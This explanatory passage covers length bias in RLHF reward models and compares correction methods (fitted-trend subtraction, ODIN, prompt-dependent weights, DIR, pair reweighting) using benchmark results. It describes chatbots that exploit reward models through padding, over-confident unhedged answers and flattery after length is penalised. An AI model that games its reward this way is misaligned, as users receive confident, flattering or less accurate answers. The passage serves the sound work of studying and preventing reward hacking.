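The longer response scores 0.9 points higher on average, so bringing the correlation to zero means subtracting 0.9 from every long response's score. Although the model never rewarded padding, this correction makes it penalise useful tips. It then scores the worse response higher in all 40 pairs of the second row, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 60%.

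The better target is for padding to have no effect on reward, whatever the correlation between reward and length. Zhao and colleagues use a method that minimises a correlation of this kind, but they leave open whether human preferences are independent of length.

### Easy, normal and hard comparisons

The benchmark RM-Bench avoids this problem by varying style separately from correctness. It has 1,327 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. As Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) explain in *Patterning in Practice*, each correct and each incorrect response comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons, in three levels of difficulty.

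- Easy: the correct response has the richer style.
- Normal: both responses have the same style.
- Hard: the incorrect response has the richer style.

A reward model that favors long, formatted text does well on the easy level and badly on the hard one. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, for example, scores 88.9% on easy comparisons, 71.9% on normal and 42.1% on hard. A model that ignores style should score about the same on all three. A later model from the same series, trained on a far larger preference set, comes closer to this, with scores of 97.6%, 96.9% and 93.5%. A model can therefore score high on the hard level without doing worse on the easy one.

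### Subtracting a fitted length trend

The simplest correction adjusts a reward model's scores without changing the model. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that changes slowly with length. To estimate the bias for one response, they take the responses closest to it in character count, fit a straight line relating score to length, with the closest responses weighted most, and use the line's value at that response's length. They do this for every response and subtract each estimate from the corresponding score. They tried the method on 33 reward models.

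Suppose the curve is at 1.2 points for 800 characters and 2.0 points for 1,600. Subtracting it lowers an 800-character response from 1.5 to 0.3 and a 1,600-character response from 1.9 to −0.1, so the shorter one now ranks higher. The correction needs no labels or training, but it assumes that long and short responses are equally good on average. If they aren't, it subtracts substance along with the bias.

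*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* includes an independent test of this method on the reward model FsfairX. On RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.0% where the preferred response was shorter and fell only from 95.1% to 93.5% where it was longer. The results on RM-Bench were quite different.

| FsfairX on RM-Bench | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
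|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Fitted trend subtracted | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

The fitted correction turned the model's bias towards rich style into a bias against it, without changing overall accuracy. The corrected model did 20 points better when the correct response had the plainer style than when it had the richer one. The cruder fixed penalty did better here, probably because it was weaker.

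A retest in *Reward Bias Substitution* suggests a reason for the overshoot. On AlpacaEval, the fitted correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward across all responses from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models ended up with negative correlations, and in three of them the correlation was larger in size than before. If some prompts attract responses that are both long and highly scored, a curve fitted to all prompts includes that difference between prompts in its estimate of the length effect, so the correction subtracts too much within each prompt.

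On school mathematics problems, all five models had positive correlations after the same correction, and four of the correlations were larger than before. When the researchers used the corrected scores to choose among candidate answers, one model's choices were 3.6 percentage points less accurate.

### Separating length from quality during training

Another approach gives the reward model two outputs, often called heads, on top of one shared network. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a length head and a quality head on the same preference pairs, with an extra loss that strengthens the first head's correlation with length and reduces the second's. They then discarded the length head and trained the chatbot on the quality head alone.

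Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that discarding length altogether goes too far, because some prompts call for longer answers. They keep both heads and add a third that reads only the prompt and sets how much length should count:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the quality score, $\ell$ the length score and $w$ the weight for that prompt. Training rewards $\ell$ for correlating with token count and penalises $q$ for doing so. It also keeps the two heads' weights at right angles, so that they can't both use the same direction in the shared network.

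They compared four reward models trained on WebGPT. The last two columns show how often each model disagreed with the raters.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures, longer response preferred | Failures, shorter response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Trained on length-balanced pairs | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
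| Prompt-dependent weight | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing and ODIN removed the correlation with length, but both lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failures on pairs where people had chosen the longer response. The prompt-dependent model had the correlation closest to zero and the highest accuracy. A near-zero correlation is therefore not enough to tell whether a correction kept the useful signal.

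Bu and colleagues call the two groups "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" queries, but they sorted the pairs by which response was longer and which one won. A single comparison can't establish how long a response the prompt needed. Accuracy also measures agreement with the same raters, so if they favored padding, a model that stops favoring it will score lower. The prompt-dependent weight has the same weakness because it is also learned from those labels.

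Training a chatbot on each of the four reward models gave some further evidence. Its responses averaged 198 tokens before this training, and afterwards 261 with the standard reward model, 125 with the balanced one, 206 with ODIN's and 228 with the prompt-dependent one. GPT-4o compared each corrected chatbot with the standard one. The balanced chatbot won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%, and the prompt-dependent one won 37% and lost 28%. The balanced chatbot may have lost some comparisons because its responses, which were less than half as long as the standard chatbot's, left out content.

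Bu and colleagues also checked whether the weight on length adapts to the setting, using pairs from four of SHP's Reddit communities. They lengthened the chosen response and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and measured how much accuracy changed. The prompt-dependent model's reliance on length varied between communities in roughly the same way as the correlation between length and human ratings, while ODIN's reliance was low.

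### Penalising information about length

Correlation only captures straight-line relationships. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replace it with mutual information, which captures any kind of dependence. Their method, DIR, aims for

$$\max \; I(\text{predicted preference};\, x, y, \bar{y}) \;-\; \lambda\, I(\text{predicted preference};\, b)$$

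where $y$ and $\bar{y}$ are the two responses, $b$ records which one is longer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The first term rewards the model for using the prompt and responses to predict the label. The second penalises predictions that reveal which response is longer.

Neither term can be calculated directly. For the first, Li and colleagues use a lower bound, and maximising it turns out to be the same as minimising the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For the second, they use an upper bound. The prediction comes from the network's internal representations of the two responses, so it can't contain more information about length than those representations do. A small helper network $q$ looks at the difference between the representations, $\Delta h$, and guesses which response is longer. Over a batch of $B$ pairs, the penalty is

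$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\right]$$

The first part measures how well the helper predicts the length order of each pair. The second measures how well the same predictions fit the length orders of randomly matched pairs. If the representations contain no information about length, the two parts are equal and the penalty is zero. If each order is equally common and the helper assigns its predictions a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, the penalty is 1.27 bits, although the predictions contain only 0.53 bits of information about length. The penalty can therefore be a loose upper bound, and it is only a reliable one if the helper predicts well. For this reason, training alternates between improving the helper and improving the reward model.

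DIR's penalty measures how much the reward model's representation reveals about length, whereas conditional usable information measures how much the text reveals about people's choices. In the invented set of 100 pairs, the correct response was longer in 80, so the choices of an ideal reward model that ignores length would still give 0.28 bits of information about which response is longer. DIR would penalise those 0.28 bits.

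Li and colleagues trained reward models on about 80,000 Skywork pairs, starting from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. On RM-Bench, the correlation between reward and length was 0.533 with standard training and 0.468 with DIR. DIR had the lowest correlation of the methods they compared, but most of the correlation remained. This may be partly because $b$ records only which response is longer, not by how much. Some of the remaining correlation may also be legitimate, since RM-Bench's detailed versions can contain more information than the short ones.

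The strength of the correction matters a great deal.

| Reward model on RM-Bench | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-dependent weight (Bu and colleagues' method) | 90.3% | 71.5% | 47.9% |
| DIR, $\lambda = 1$ | 88.9% | 73.6% | 47.9% |
| DIR, $\lambda = 10$ | 74.9% | 71.3% | 64.4% |

Raising $\lambda$ to 10 brought the levels closer together and gave the best total on RM-Bench. But accuracy on RewardBench dropped significantly, which Li and colleagues call over-correction. They chose $\lambda = 1$, where RewardBench accuracy was highest, though they would have chosen 10 if they had used only RM-Bench.

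A chatbot trained with DIR's scores wrote shorter responses than the starting model (679 tokens against 754) and scored higher on average across nine benchmarks (66.2% against 62.8%). About three quarters of that gain came from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, and reading comprehension got worse. On AlpacaEval, with a statistical control for length, the chatbot won 19.7% of comparisons against a GPT-4 model, while one trained with a standard Skywork reward model won 13.2%.

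### Reweighting pairs by length alone

Wang and colleagues tried to correct the training data instead. For each of 74,508 Skywork pairs, they estimated how giving the pair more weight would change a reward model's loss on RM-Bench's three difficulty levels. They then gave more weight to pairs that should help on the hard level and less to pairs that mainly help on the easy one.

The resulting weights were lower, on average, for pairs whose chosen response was longer. To check whether length was all that mattered, the researchers trained another model with weights based only on the difference in word count.

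| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (control) | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Reweighted by estimated effect | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Reweighted by length alone | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

Length-only reweighting replaced the model's bias towards length with a bias against it. Its 30-point gain on the hard level is the largest in the table, but the model's accuracy is now 26 points lower on easy comparisons than on hard ones. A model without a style bias would score about the same on every level. On easy comparisons, where the correct response has the richer style, this model rates the wrong response higher more than half the time. It also lost nine points on RewardBench 2, which uses separate prompts, so the damage isn't confined to RM-Bench.

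The formula for the weights makes this unsurprising. Let $\zeta$ be the chosen response's lead in words, measured in standard deviations from the average lead. Filling in the paper's figures, the weight is about

$$0.97 - 2.47\,\zeta \qquad \text{for } -1 \le \zeta \le 1$$

and 1 for all other pairs. At $\zeta = -1$ a pair counts more than three times as much as normal. Above $\zeta = 0.39$ the weight is negative, which Wang and colleagues implement by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. The model was therefore trained to prefer the shorter, rejected response in many pairs. They ran this comparison once and didn't tune its strength, and they acknowledge that a gentler version might work better.

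Their own method also lost useful signal in one area. RM-Bench includes prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where a full answer is right and a refusal is wrong. Over five runs, accuracy on the easy version of these prompts fell by 44 points. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal because it answered the question. The method had given these pairs little weight and had reversed about a quarter of them. Restoring their normal weight reduced the loss to 13 points and kept the gain on hard comparisons.

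### When another bias takes over

Even a correction that removes exactly the right amount of length bias may cause other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that training a chatbot against a corrected reward model still pushes it towards whatever scores well. If length no longer raises the score, the chatbot may learn to exploit another feature associated with high scores, such as sounding confident.

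The researchers tested this by training a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They trained four copies at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
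| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the chatbot became more confident and less accurate. A multiple-choice test would have missed the problem, because accuracy on those questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't responsible. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes up words, and that reward models score unhedged answers higher. The experiment doesn't establish that confidence caused the drop in accuracy, since shorter responses may also have left out reasoning that a small model needs.

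Substitution requires other features that are correlated with the corrected one and partly informative about quality. Length and flattery seem to be linked in this way. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people who described a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although the training experiment found no significant increase in it.

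Li and colleagues' results suggest a similar tension. When they corrected a reward model for flattery alone, it resisted flattering wrong answers 88.6% of the time. When they also corrected it for length, the rate fell to 84.4%, still above the uncorrected model's 82.6%.

*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the true quality of every response is known. This is because the outcome depends on which chatbot is then trained, and two chatbots can respond differently to the same reward model. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are. The researchers recommend training at least two different chatbots, or having the reward model choose among their responses, and then measuring quality, length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published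 works they surveyed reports enough to rule out substitution.

### An acceptance test

Three checks cover most of the failures above.

1. Measure accuracy before and after the correction, separately for pairs won by the longer and the shorter response. Falling below 50% in either group is a warning sign.
2. Check that the score gap still adds as much information about the labels beyond length.
3. Let the old and new reward models choose among fresh responses, or train a chatbot on each. Compare correctness, confidence, flattery, formatting and refusals.

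Zhao and colleagues' results allow a rough version of the first two checks. They train a small network to predict reward from length alone, allowing for a curved relationship, and train the reward model to give rewards that are uncorrelated with those predictions. The last column below uses their accuracies to estimate how much the reward model's choice adds to knowing which response is longer.

| Reward model | Accuracy, longer response won | Accuracy, shorter response won | Added information (bits) |
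|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | 0.11 |
| Qwen, ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 0.11 |
| Qwen, Zhao and colleagues' method | 73.6% | 65.7% | 0.11 |
| Gemma, standard | 80.9% | 47.6% | 0.07 |
| Gemma, ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 0.08 |
| Gemma, Zhao and colleagues' method | 69.1% | 66.4% | 0.09 |

Both corrections narrowed the gap between the groups without reducing the added information, and on Gemma they increased that information. These reward models had evidently learned something besides which response was longer, and the corrections preserved it. The Gemma model's 69.1% and 66.4% are nearly equal, but noisy labels alone can produce a gap, so the model could still slightly prefer short responses.

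For the third check, Zhao and colleagues trained chatbots on labels from each reward model. With Qwen, their correction shortened the average response from 254 to 174 tokens and raised the length-controlled win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%. They didn't measure confidence or flattery.
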